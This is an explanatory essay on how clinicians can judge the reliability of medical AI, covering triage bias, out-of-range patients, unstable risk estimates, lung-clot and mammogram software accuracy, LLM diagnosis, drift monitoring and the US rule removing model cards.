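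*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) cites research based on more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, in which identical cases received a less urgent rating about 2.1% more often when the patient was female. A gap this small would hardly affect a doctor's confidence in any single rating, but it could delay care for many women across a busy emergency department.

A clinician who consults an LLM can leave out details such as income or sexuality when they have no bearing on the case. If a detail might be relevant, the clinician can ask more than once with it and more than once without it to see whether the advice depends on it.

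### Patients outside the tested range

A model's published accuracy hardly applies to patients who differ greatly from those it was tested on. For example, a sepsis model built and tested only on adults could give a healthy newborn a high risk score, because a heart rate of 140 is normal for a newborn but worrying in a resting adult.

It could also report that risk with great confidence. A model calculates its score from patterns in its training data, and it still produces a score for a patient unlike anyone in those data. Unless the developers add a separate check, the score doesn't show how different that patient is. A similar problem arises when a tool has to choose from a fixed list. DERM sorts lesions into seven categories, including three types of skin cancer and one for benign lesions. A tool limited to those categories has to put a rarer cancer in one of them, and it may do so with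 a high score.

LLMs can be as confident about unfamiliar patients as about familiar ones. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) reports that Maximin Lange and colleagues at King's College London and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed this when they tested LLMs on medical cases. A model would give a fluent recommendation for a patient whose circumstances were outside the conditions in which researchers had validated it, with the same confidence score as for a textbook case. *Beyond overconfidence* partly blames developers who optimise systems purely for benchmarks, which can leave gaps in knowledge hidden behind fluent answers.

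*Hearsay* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Models that read both images and text gave diagnoses even when they received no image, and the diagnoses varied with the description of the patient. This could happen in a hospital if a scan failed to load.

LLMs sometimes handle unfamiliar data better than older software does. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that LLMs held up better than conventional machine learning in emergency triage when the patients changed or data were missing. But a more robust model can still make errors, and its confidence score may not show which answers are wrong.

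Developers can reduce the problem. Lange's group designed a framework called BODHI that prompts a model to express doubt and ask for missing information. With BODHI, the share of cases in which one model asked a suitable clarifying question rose from less than 8% to 97%, and another model's share rose from zero to about 74%. So far the researchers have tried BODHI only on written cases. In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly argues that hospitals should require evidence that a tool's uncertainty rises for unfamiliar patients and that it can pass such cases to a person. Without that evidence, a clinician shouldn't take a high score as a sign that the patient is similar to those the tool was tested on.

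### Why one patient's risk can be unstable

Even a patient well within the tested range can get very different risk estimates from equally good models. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, using models that estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They created 594 versions by varying reasonable choices, such as the type of model, how to measure the tumour and which of three hospitals supplied the training patients. They trained each version on 100 different samples and applied all 59,400 resulting models to the same 100 women.

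The models performed well on average, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. But even with 10,000 patients in each training sample, the middle 95% of the risk estimates for a single woman spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points for one woman. At a 10% risk, a common threshold for recommending specialist surgery, an average of 11% of the models gave a different result from the majority.

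When only the sample varied, increasing it from 400 patients to 10,000 cut the average range from 22 points to 4. But a bigger sample hardly changes the rest of the variation, which came from the researchers' choices and the hospitals. Barreñada and colleagues had to generate the larger samples artificially from real patients' data, but they also found large variation with the real data.

A model can still be accurate on average because its errors for individuals can cancel out within a group. For example, one model might give two women cancer risks of 5% and 35%, while another reverses the two figures. Both predict an average risk of 20%, so both look accurate if a fifth of a large group of such women turn out to have cancer. But each woman would get different advice depending on which model was used.

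Barreñada and colleagues think a model that improves decisions across many patients is still worth using. But a gynaecologist who sees an estimate of 12% shouldn't treat it as clearly above a threshold of 10%, since an equally good model might have given 7%. The patient's wishes should count for more in a case like that.

### Whether people adjust for how common a condition is

Many people don't take prevalence into account when they interpret a test result, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) recounts a classic question that researchers put to 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease? If the test catches every case, 1,000 people produce one true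 positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%, but someone who ignores the base rate might say 95%.

To study the effects of AI advice, Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 members of the British public to decide whether fictional patients had a cold, flu or dengue fever. The participants learned that colds are the most common human disease, flu is common and dengue is very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. For each patient, they saw ten symptoms that fit more than one of the diseases, chose a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer.

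Before seeing the advice, participants chose flu about as often as a cold. They chose dengue about 63% as often as a cold, which the researchers took as a sign that participants neglected its rarity only a little. I would call the neglect large, since the participants had just read that dengue hardly ever occurs in Europe.

AI advice could make this better or worse. After advice from a model trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, participants chose dengue and flu less often. Advice from a model trained mostly on dengue cases doubled the odds of choosing dengue over a cold, compared with the balanced model's advice. As the session went on, people using the skewed model chose dengue more often even before they saw its advice. The participants were not clinicians, and the researchers deliberately made half of the AI's advice wrong, so the effect may differ in size in a hospital.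 But a tool trained where a disease is common could distort a doctor's sense of how common it is elsewhere.

### Judging fit at the bedside

A clinician can't measure a tool's accuracy for one patient, but can usually answer a few questions about whether the published figures apply:

- **How likely did the disease seem before the output?** If it seemed much less likely than for the patients in the tests, a positive output deserves less confidence and a negative one more.
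- **Did the developers intend the tool for this patient?** DERM is for adults, so its result for a 15-year-old's mole has no tested accuracy behind it.
- **If the patient has the disease, is it likely to be early, small or unusual?** The tool is then more likely to miss it, so a negative output is less reassuring.
- **Could something else imitate the disease or hide it?** Scars from an old lung clot are one example.
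- **Did the tool receive the right scan and the right patient details?**

The opposite mistake is to dismiss an output because of a difference that doesn't affect accuracy. In one study in DePry and colleagues' review, lung damage from COVID-19 didn't make lung-clot software less accurate, though a radiologist might reasonably expect it to. In another, accuracy held up when the dye injection was poor to moderate. Anyone who ignored alerts on those scans would have missed useful information.

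When nobody has tested whether a difference between patients affects accuracy, the clinician should ask how it could affect what the software reads. A patient's insurance can't change how a clot looks on a scan, though another lung disease might. Even a real effect may call for only a modest adjustment. Suppose a radiologist fears that an untested condition doubles the false-alarm rate of an FDA-cleared clot-detection tool. If 15% of patients with that condition have clots, an alert would still raise the chance of a clot from 15% to about 82%, compared with 90% at the usual false-alarm rate.

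## How accuracy changes with the type of data and the task

Suppose a radiologist knows that about nine in ten of a lung-clot tool's alerts are right. That figure comes from scans that doctors ordered because they suspected a clot, with the dye timed to fill the arteries of the lungs. Some hospitals also run the software on other chest scans, such as those that show whether a cancer has spread. Alerts on these scans look the same on the screen, but the software's record on suspected clots is a poor guide to how often they are right.

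### Suspected clots and clots found by chance

The Mater hospital in Dublin used Aidoc for both tasks. According to *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, the software analysed scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons and found 21 of the 32 clots on them. With so few clots, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 48% to 80%. Even 80% is well below the 92.5% that DePry and colleagues found for suspected clots, mostly in studies of the same product.

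Dye timing may explain part of the gap. For scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis, the Dublin hospital waited 75 seconds after injecting the dye, and by then much of it has left the lung arteries. Aidoc found 9 of 16 clots on scans from this late phase and 12 of 16 on earlier ones, but these numbers are too small to be conclusive. Clots found by chance also tend to be small, and 26 of the 35 in Dublin were in the smaller branches. *External validation of a top-ranked model* (2026) tested a different lung-clot model, which missed no clots in the central arteries but could not reliably detect those in the smallest branches.

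In Dublin, the tool was much better at confirming an unsuspected clot than at ruling one out. It raised 27 alerts on 4,344 scans, and 21 of them (78%) were right, even though only about 0.7% of patients had a clot. When it raised no alert, the chance of a clot fell to 0.25%, which means the odds were divided by about 3. At the pooled accuracy for suspected clots, they would be divided by about 13.

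The software never analysed 21.3% of the eligible scans. About half of those were scans of the heart or the neck arteries, many of which the hospital's system had failed to send to the software. Three of the patients whose scans were not analysed had clots. The sensitivity may also be too high, because the reference standard was the radiology report. Radiologists could see the software's alerts when they wrote the reports, and a clot that both the radiologist and the software missed would not be counted as a miss.

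*Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* (2026) reports almost the opposite pattern to Dublin for clots found by chance in cancer patients. Sensitivity was about 97%, but a low share of alerts were correct, and lymph nodes and motion blur caused most of the false ones. The review advises radiologists to rely on negative results and check positive ones carefully. Different products, thresholds or reference standards could explain the conflict.

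Viz PE is a commercial product built only for scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, and its maker reports a sensitivity of 91%. Troutt, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of an Automated Pulmonary Embolism (PE) Detection Algorithm*, found that it caught 8 of 15 clots on scans for suspected clots and 1 of 7 on other scans. There were too few clots to measure the difference between the two kinds of scan, but the results don't support using the maker's figure for either kind at the hospital studied.

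### How the types of data compare

Accuracy figures for different types of data are hard to compare, because testers score them against different versions of the truth.

| Data | Usual reference standard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Biopsy, plus years of follow-up | A later cancer may not have been visible at the time |
| Chest X-rays | Radiologists' readings, or a CT scan within days | Radiologists miss things, and CT shows things no X-ray can |
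| CT scans for lung clots | Radiologists' readings of the same scan | Radiologists and software may miss the same small clots |
| Tissue slides | Specialist pathologists' readings | Pathologists disagree, especially about a cancer's grade |
| Heart tracings | Cardiologists' readings for rhythm; ultrasound for pumping strength | Cardiologists disagree, and ultrasound has its own errors |
| Written cases | The final diagnosis, or doctors' marks for the answer | The final diagnosis may be wrong, and markers differ |

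The reference standard can greatly change an AI tool's measured accuracy. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammogram software on 115,973 women in Britain. Its sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only the cancers that doctors found at that screening. For the same software outputs, it fell to 54.1% when they also counted cancers diagnosed over the next 39 months. The first human reader's sensitivity was 43.7% by the longer count, so the software did well against this harder standard.

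Accuracy figures for AI on chest X-rays can leave out abnormalities that the X-ray doesn't show. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026) used CT scans to confirm 3,573 abnormalities, but scored the software only on the 55.4% that were visible on the matching X-ray. That is fair to the software, but it excluded three-quarters of the nodules found on CT. This matters to a doctor who wants to know whether a patient has a small lung nodule, because a clear X-ray can't rule one out, whether a doctor or software reads it.

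The prospective evidence is strongest for mammograms, because of the MASAI trial. Chest X-rays have also been tested in a large randomised trial, but the result was disappointing. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, studied 93,326 X-rays at five British hospital groups. On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. Radiologists' reports then came about 13 hours sooner, but patients still waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis barely changed. The hospitals probably lacked the capacity to act on the faster reports. The trial provides little evidence about how much to trust the AI's flags, because its findings were available on every day of the trial. The accuracy figures for each finding come only from X-rays on which the AI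 and the radiologist disagreed, so they leave out the cases that both got right.

For prostate tissue slides, *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* (2026) cites a pooled sensitivity of 96% and specificity of 95%. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (2026) followed 1,613 cases at three English centres. When pathologists consulted the software after their own reading, they changed the diagnosis or grade of 21 of 386 patients, and five of those changes could have affected treatment. The study measured what pathologists reported and how quickly, which is useful but weaker evidence than a trial that measures patients' health. For lung clots on CT, most of the evidence is retrospective. In Dublin, reports of clots found by chance rose from 0.35% to 0.63% of scans after a hospital began using Aidoc, but the hospital compared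 two different years, and radiologists may simply have been looking harder.

How testers measure accuracy on heart data depends on the task. Software can use a heart tracing to name the rhythm or to estimate whether the heart pumps weakly. Testers usually compare the rhythm result with the judgement of people who read the same tracing, but they can compare the pumping estimate with a separate test, an ultrasound. Software also reads ultrasounds, but Bennett, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, found few prospective or randomised studies of this use.

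### Scanners, settings and image quality

A change of scanner can make a tool unreliable without affecting its AUROC. Suppose a new machine produces slightly sharper images that add five points to every patient's score. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC is the same. But if the alert threshold is 50, everyone who would have scored 45 to 49 now gets an alert. Sensitivity and false alarms both rise.

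Something similar happened with Google's mammogram software, which recalled 6.3% of women scanned on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those scanned on a newer one. Kelly and colleagues also ran the software silently at two London screening services, with a threshold based on images from several years earlier. After about two weeks, it was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, two to three times the rate of the first human readers, although the AUROC was still 0.98. Raising the threshold lowered the recall rates to 6.7% and 10%.

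Slide scanners can also affect how well a model's predicted risks match actual risks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study of identical slides on different scanners, in which this match shifted although the AUROC was largely stable. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) points out that when this happens, a fixed threshold has a different sensitivity on each scanner.

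Some models give consistent results across scanners. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) compared the grades that three models gave to the same prostate slides on three scanners. Agreement ranged from 0.87 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Most slides got the same grade every time, and most of the rest moved by only one grade.

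Accuracy also depends on image quality, which is often worst for the sickest patients. Staff use portable X-ray machines for people who are too ill to leave their beds. One of the two tools that Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues tested found 72.3% of cases of fluid around the lungs on standard X-rays but only 44.7% on portable ones. The other tool's detection rate fell only slightly, from 85.6% to 82.6%. A hospital could therefore choose the first tool on its overall record and get poor results in intensive care. According to Bennett and colleagues, software that estimates the heart's pumping strength from ultrasound also makes larger errors when the images are poor.

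### When platforms measure the same artery differently

Software that measures something can go wrong in more ways than software that answers yes or no. To measure plaque, the fatty and chalky deposits in the walls of the heart's arteries, software traces each artery on a CT scan, outlines its inner channel and outer wall, and sorts the material in between by how strongly it blocks X-rays. It then adds up the volume. Each step adds some error to the final result.

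Plaque volume is worth measuring because patients with more plaque have more heart attacks. But Qin, Moghadasi and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review, *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, that doctors can't assume volumes from different platforms are equivalent. In the largest comparison they found, two tools measured the same 170 patients and gave median plaque volumes of 67.0 mm³ and 50.8 mm³. An older study of three commercial platforms in 47 patients also found systematic differences.

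These studies are small, and the largest includes a prototype tool that is not for sale. Qin and colleagues found no comparison of the major commercial platforms large enough to show how much they disagree. The disagreement could be smaller or larger than these studies suggest.

Vendors often report that their measurements correlate closely with a reference, but closely correlated measurements can still differ substantially. If one tool always gave twice the volume of another, their results would correlate perfectly. In one study of 38 patients, plaque volumes from different scanners had correlations of 0.85 to 0.95, yet average differences were as high as 164 mm³.

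Plaque measurements also depend on the scanner. Photon-counting CT, a newer technology with sharper images, gave total plaque volumes nearly a third lower than conventional CT. Almost all the thresholds for high risk, including one of 564 mm³, come from conventional scanners. A patient whose plaque measures 600 mm³ on a conventional scanner might measure little more than 400 mm³ on a photon-counting one, and would fall below that threshold without any change in their arteries.

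In a manufacturer-funded study, doctors changed the treatment or testing of 51.3% of 972 patients after seeing the plaque analysis. No randomised trial has yet reported whether such changes prevent heart attacks. Published accuracy figures may be too high, since most validation studies left out scans too poor to read, often without reporting how many.

Qin and colleagues did find that the software's measurements from different moments in the heartbeat on the same scan agreed almost perfectly. A cardiologist can therefore be fairly confident that a patient with a very high measured volume has a lot of plaque. A volume just above a treatment threshold deserves much less confidence, unless the threshold came from the same software and type of scanner. So does a small rise since the last scan if the hospital has since changed its software or type of scanner.

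### General-purpose LLMs

Software that detects lung clots has one or two tasks, but a doctor can ask an LLM almost anything. The best-known results are for written diagnostic cases. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports that in a Harvard-led study, OpenAI's o1-preview matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at emergency triage, recommending tests and managing cases. A doctor with a puzzling case therefore has good reason to take an LLM's suggestions seriously.

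That result doesn't establish how much to trust a particular answer by default. If four of the patients in a 100-case test have lung clots, an LLM could miss all four and still get 90 cases right. A single score doesn't show the model's sensitivity for clots, or how often it would suspect one in a patient who has none. Test cases also tend to be unusual, whereas most people who come to an emergency department with chest pain don't have such rare conditions. And in a written case, somebody has already examined the patient and decided which facts to include. In practice, if a doctor doesn't notice a swollen leg, the LLM won't have that information.

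To build a validation record for the task, a hospital would have to choose one model and one set of instructions, then run a silent trial on the ordinary notes of consecutive patients.

Success with written cases is even weaker evidence of accuracy with medical images. A good score on an image test can also mislead, because some of the right answers may come from the accompanying text. Some models in *Hearsay* gave diagnoses without receiving an image. Testers can check for this by repeating the test without the images. Only the difference between the two scores is evidence that the model can read images. With published cases, such as those Horiuchi and colleagues gave to GPT-5 and two other LLMs, the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

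Accuracy can also depend heavily on how much text the model receives. Qin and colleagues used LLMs to choose papers for their plaque review from 1,415 shortened titles. A second search, in which Claude Opus 5.5 screened the full titles and abstracts of the 1,280 rejected papers, added 110 eligible papers to the 121 already in the review. A doctor who types a one-line question instead of pasting in the patient's notes may lose a similar amount of accuracy.

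An LLM's validation record can go out of date quickly. OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024 and had replaced it by the time the Harvard-led study came out, so a doctor who read about the study and opened ChatGPT would have been using a different model. The newer model was probably better at diagnosis overall, but new models don't improve at everything. GPT-5, for example, did no better than GPT-4o on Omar and colleagues' tests of bias. Specialised software can also change unevenly. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) found that a newer version of a mammogram tool gave its highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share stayed at about 45% for cancers that appeared between screenings.

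An LLM provider may replace the model without changing the product's name. A hospital that has tested an LLM product should record the exact version and treat the result as out of date when the version changes, at least until it has repeated the test on a sample of cases.

### Whether sorting by data type is too coarse

"AI for chest X-rays" may be too broad a category to have a single default level of confidence. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues ran two commercial tools on the same X-rays, and their results support this concern. The table gives each tool's sensitivity for patients with a visible abnormality.

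| Finding | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 78.1% | 23.3% |
| Lung nodule | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 91.3% | 60.5% |
| Cloudy areas in the lungs | 79.6% | 74.9% |

Some of the gap comes from the thresholds the makers chose. Tool B missed more fluid but wrongly flagged only 4.5% of patients without any, compared with 12.9% for Tool A. For collapsed lungs, by contrast, about 38% of Tool A's alerts were right and only 4% of Tool B's, though just 20 of the cases were visible on X-ray. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) found that another commercial system did best on collapsed lungs and fractures, the findings on which Tool B did badly.

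Accuracy on other types of data varies as much. On CT, the best lung-clot results are close to perfect, but *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* (2026) found that two lung-nodule tools missed 11% to 20% of nodules and made five to eight false marks per scan. Radiologists missed fewer nodules and made fewer false marks. On mammograms, Kelly and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.978 for cancers found at screening. In *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, by Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026), four tools that predict later cancer from a negative mammogram had AUROCs of only 0.65 to 0.72. Even with the best tool, only about 1 in 19 women with scores in the top 4% developed cancer during about five years of follow-up.

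By comparison, the headline sensitivities for different types of data are close together: 91% for cancers found on mammograms, 92.5% for suspected clots on CT and 96% for prostate cancer on slides. The objection is therefore right that clinicians can infer very little about a tool's accuracy from whether it reads X-rays or CT scans.

The type of data is more useful for working out what might have gone wrong with a particular output than for setting a default level of confidence. A radiologist should check the dye timing on a CT scan and whether an X-ray came from a portable machine, and a pathologist should ask whether the laboratory has changed its slide scanner. To set the default, the clinician needs accuracy figures for the same product and the same finding. If there are none, results from other products that do the same task can serve as a starting point, though sometimes a very rough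 one. A doctor who knew only that Tool A finds 78% of visible fractures and Tool B finds 23% would have little idea what to expect from a third tool.

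## Whether accuracy lasts and whether a hospital would notice a fall

A radiologist whose hospital tested its lung-clot software two years ago has accuracy figures for the right product, finding and patients, but those figures may be out of date. Since then, the hospital may have bought a new scanner, begun scanning patients who are less likely to have a clot, or installed a new version of the software. Any of these changes can affect how often an alert is right.

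### Why accuracy changes

Drift is a change in a tool's accuracy over time. Most medical imaging AI is "locked", meaning it doesn't learn after release, so any drift usually comes from changes in the patients or the data. In a joint statement from five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) tell users to expect a locked model's performance to decline.

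Changes in patients and treatment can both contribute to a fall in accuracy. EuroSCORE's estimates of the risk of death from heart surgery rose over a decade, which suggests that surgeons were operating on patients with more risk factors. The actual death rate fell over the same period, which suggests that care had improved.

New equipment can have a faster effect. Google's mammogram software, for example, flagged a much larger share of women for recall when they were scanned on a newer machine than on an older one.

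A software update can also cause drift. Brady and colleagues cite a commercial breast-screening tool whose recall rate changed substantially after an update. Its threshold had to be adjusted before its accuracy was acceptable again.

Tools that read hospital records can also lose accuracy when coding or clinical practice changes. In October 2015, US hospitals switched to a new set of diagnosis codes, and the code for uncomplicated type 2 diabetes changed from 250.00 to E11.9. A model that looked only for the old code would have treated patients with the new code as if they didn't have diabetes. Similarly, a sepsis model may have learned that doctors order a lactate test when they are worried. If the hospital starts ordering the test for every emergency patient, the model may give high scores to people nobody is worried about.

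A hospital usually knows when it starts using a new scanner or a new set of codes, so it can retest the tool then. A gradual change in the patients is much easier to overlook.

### What a hospital can watch

Staff can monitor the data going into a tool, the results coming out, or whether those results are right.

| What staff track | Examples for a lung-clot tool | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
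| Inputs | Scanner model, scan settings, patients' ages | Changes nobody thought to record, and faults in the software itself |
| Outputs | Share of scans with an alert, share never analysed | A modest fall in sensitivity, or two errors that cancel out |
| Accuracy | Alerts and negative outputs compared with expert readings | A fall too recent or too small to show in the cases checked |

Inputs are the easiest to monitor, because each scan's file already lists details such as the machine's manufacturer. Brady and colleagues suggest recording the inputs' characteristics when the hospital accepts the tool, then retesting the tool if those characteristics change in a relevant way. A change in inputs is only a reason to check the tool's accuracy, since many changes do no harm.

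Tracking outputs works well for detecting large problems. When two London screening services ran Google's software silently, the excess recalls showed up after about two weeks. Tracking can also reveal scans that never reached the software, like the 21.3% of eligible scans that Aidoc didn't analyse in Dublin.

Counting alerts is a poor way to detect a moderate fall in sensitivity. A hospital that scans 1,000 patients a month for suspected clots, 15% of whom have one, would get about 251 alerts a month from software as accurate as the older models that Soffer and colleagues reviewed. If sensitivity fell from 88% to 80%, it would get about 239. Chance alone typically moves the monthly count by about 14 in either direction, so the drop would not stand out. A year of data might reveal the decline, but the count would fall by the same amount if sensitivity held steady and the share of patients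 with clots dropped from 15% to 13.4%.

A hospital can tell whether the tool has become worse only by checking its accuracy, which requires someone to establish the correct answer for each case. Many hospitals could use the radiologist's final report as that answer with little extra work. Brady and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for measurements that people can't easily reproduce at scale, or for risk scores that nobody can verify until later.

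### How long a fall can stay hidden

In that example, the software's misses rise from 18 to 30 a month. If ten radiologists share the work, each reads 100 scans a month, and the software misses about one more clot among them than before. Even a radiologist who caught every miss would have little reason to suspect that the software had changed.

A systematic check does better. If the hospital compares the software's answers with a good reference standard, the standard error of the measured sensitivity depends on *n*, the number of true clots among the scans checked:

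√(0.88 × 0.12 / *n*)

With 150 clots, the standard error is about 0.027, so a fall of 0.08 is three standard errors. The hospital sees 150 clots a month, so it can detect the fall after one month if it checks every scan. If it checks one scan in ten, it finds only 15 clots a month and needs ten months to reach 150. Where only 5% of patients have a clot, checking one scan in ten would take two and a half years.

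The hospital could act sooner, after only about 66 clots, if it investigated any fall of two standard errors or more. But chance produces an apparent fall that large in about 2% of checks. A hospital that checked ten tools every month would investigate nearly three false alarms a year, compared with about one every six years if it waited for three standard errors.

Ten months is an optimistic estimate. If the true sensitivity is now 80%, the measured figure will be above 80% about half the time, so 150 clots give only an even chance of reaching the three-error mark. For a 90% chance, the hospital needs about 345 clots, and collecting them would take nearly two years at one scan in ten.

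Reviewing only the alerts wouldn't help a hospital notice the fall sooner. The share of alerts that are correct drops only from 53% to 50%, because the number of false alarms stays the same. The extra missed clots are among the roughly 750 scans a month without an alert.

For tools that are hard to monitor continuously, or whose errors pose no immediate danger, Brady and colleagues suggest retesting on new local cases at least once a year and whenever the manufacturer releases a new version. They acknowledge that this can delay the discovery of a problem. If sensitivity fell the day after a yearly test, the software would miss about 144 extra clots before the next test, though radiologists would catch many of them. The yearly test also needs enough cases to distinguish a real fall from chance. With 30 clots in the sample, a fall from 88% to 80% is little more than one standard error.

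### How following the tool can distort the check

A hospital could avoid the problem of small samples by comparing the software with every final report. A separate program can extract the diagnosis from the text, so checking all 1,000 scans a month would cost little. But the reports become a less reliable test of the software once radiologists start to depend on it.

Suppose at first the software finds 132 of the month's 150 clots, and the radiologists find 16 of the 18 it missed. The reports contain 148 clots, so the software's sensitivity appears to be 132/148, or 89%. Later, its true sensitivity falls to 80%, and it finds only 120. By then the radiologists are used to accepting a negative output, and they find only 15 of the 30 it missed. The reports now contain 135 clots, so the software's sensitivity still appears to be 89% (120/135).

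The hospital's chart would show no change, even though the number of clots missed by both the software and the radiologist had risen from 2 a month to 15. To detect a rise like this, radiologists could read a random sample of scans without seeing the software's answer. The hospital could also look for patients who were found to have clots after their scans were reported as clear.

Models that predict a future event have the opposite problem, because a good model can look as if it has failed. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as having a 30% risk of becoming seriously ill. Without extra treatment, 30 of them would become seriously ill, as would 45 of the other 900. The model's sensitivity is then 40% (30 of 75), and 30% of its alerts are right. If staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent half of the 30 cases, only 15% of alerts appear right, and the measured sensitivity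 drops to 25% (15 of 60).

If the hospital retrained the model on these results without accounting for the treatment, it would predict a 15% risk for such patients. Staff might then stop treating them early, and 30 would again become ill. A silent trial avoids this problem because nobody acts on the outputs, but its results also go out of date. Once the model is in use, the hospital has to record who received treatment because of an alert and allow for that when it judges the model.

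None of this affects whether a lung-clot alert was right, because blood thinners can't change a scan that the hospital has already taken.

### What hospitals report doing

US hospitals report a fair amount of monitoring. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal data brief (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their record systems in 2024, up from 66% the year before. The table shows what those hospitals said about checking these tools.

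| Activity | At least some models | All or most models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Checking for bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Roughly four in ten of these hospitals did not report monitoring most of their models after launch. About half of that group monitored some or a few models, and most of the rest didn't know whether their models were monitored, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors a sepsis model, a doctor on the ward probably doesn't either.

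The study that Bielick and colleagues cite seems less encouraging, with 61% of hospitals checking accuracy and 44% checking for bias. Its data came from a 2023 survey, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Most of the rise from 61% to 82% in a year seems to come from a difference in counting. Chang and colleagues appear to use the same survey for 2023, and they report that 63% of hospitals checked "all or most models" for accuracy that year and 44% did so for bias. On that measure, the share checking accuracy rose from 63% to 71%.

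These figures probably overstate how well hospitals monitor their models. Only about half of the hospitals invited in 2024 responded, and the brief doesn't distinguish hospitals that count alerts from those that have experts review cases. The figures also cover models used for billing and scheduling.

The survey covered models linked to the record system, so it doesn't show how many hospitals monitor imaging tools such as lung-clot detectors. The evidence on imaging tools is less encouraging. Brady and colleagues cite a survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly assess their AI's diagnostic accuracy. They also think building a system for continuous monitoring would cost too much for most institutions.

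Hospitals that use the same tool could share the work of checking it by pooling their results in a registry. If ten hospitals like the one in the example each checked one scan in ten, together they would find 150 clots a month. That would be enough to detect a fall in accuracy caused by a bad software update in one month instead of ten.

A registry helps less when the cause is local. If a new scanner lowers sensitivity to 80% at one of the ten hospitals, the average falls only from 88% to 87.2%, and that hospital's own results still accumulate slowly. Results from the other sites would at least show that the software hadn't become worse everywhere. Brady and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a registry traces a decline in a brain-bleed detector's performance to a single CT scanner after an upgrade. When they wrote in January 2024, registries for AI were at the pilot stage, and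 few places had the standards or computer systems to run one.

### What a clinician can find out

A clinician can ask when someone last checked the tool, which version they tested, what they used as the correct answer and how many patients in the sample had the disease. Many hospitals have a group to ask, since 66% of those in Chang and colleagues' brief said a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating predictive AI.

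In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies hospital record systems. Since January 2025, it has required certified systems that offer a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give users 31 facts about the tool, often called a "model card". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these include the intended patients, the training data, how the tool performed in validation, and how its developer would maintain and monitor it. Developers also have to assess and manage the tool's risks.

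Both duties are about to end. ONC proposed removing them in December 2025 as part of a wider deregulation called HTI-5, and made the rule final in October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will no longer face federal certification audits of how they monitor drift.

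ONC's main argument was that hardly anyone used the cards. In a letter opposing the proposal, the California Department of Justice (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "most clinical users lack the time or technical background" to engage with them. ONC added that it had no public evidence of any doctor, nurse or administrator opening one. It also argued that the expected savings had not appeared, that other technology companies working in health care had no such duty, and that removing the duty would encourage innovation. It expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria, many of them for older technology.

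Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Michael Craige, a company founder, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* that the cards' main readers were hospital purchasing and quality committees, not bedside clinicians. The committees needed the cards to compare products and audit installed tools. When California's justice department asked hospitals about such tools, many said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased and had little insight into how it worked. The department told ONC that the agency should improve the cards if they are hard to use.

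The opponents have the better argument. A doctor on a night shift benefits if a committee read the model card before buying the tool, even though ONC is probably right that the doctor doesn't open it. Committees would need the card mainly when choosing or reviewing a product, so low use in the first year or so is weak evidence against it.

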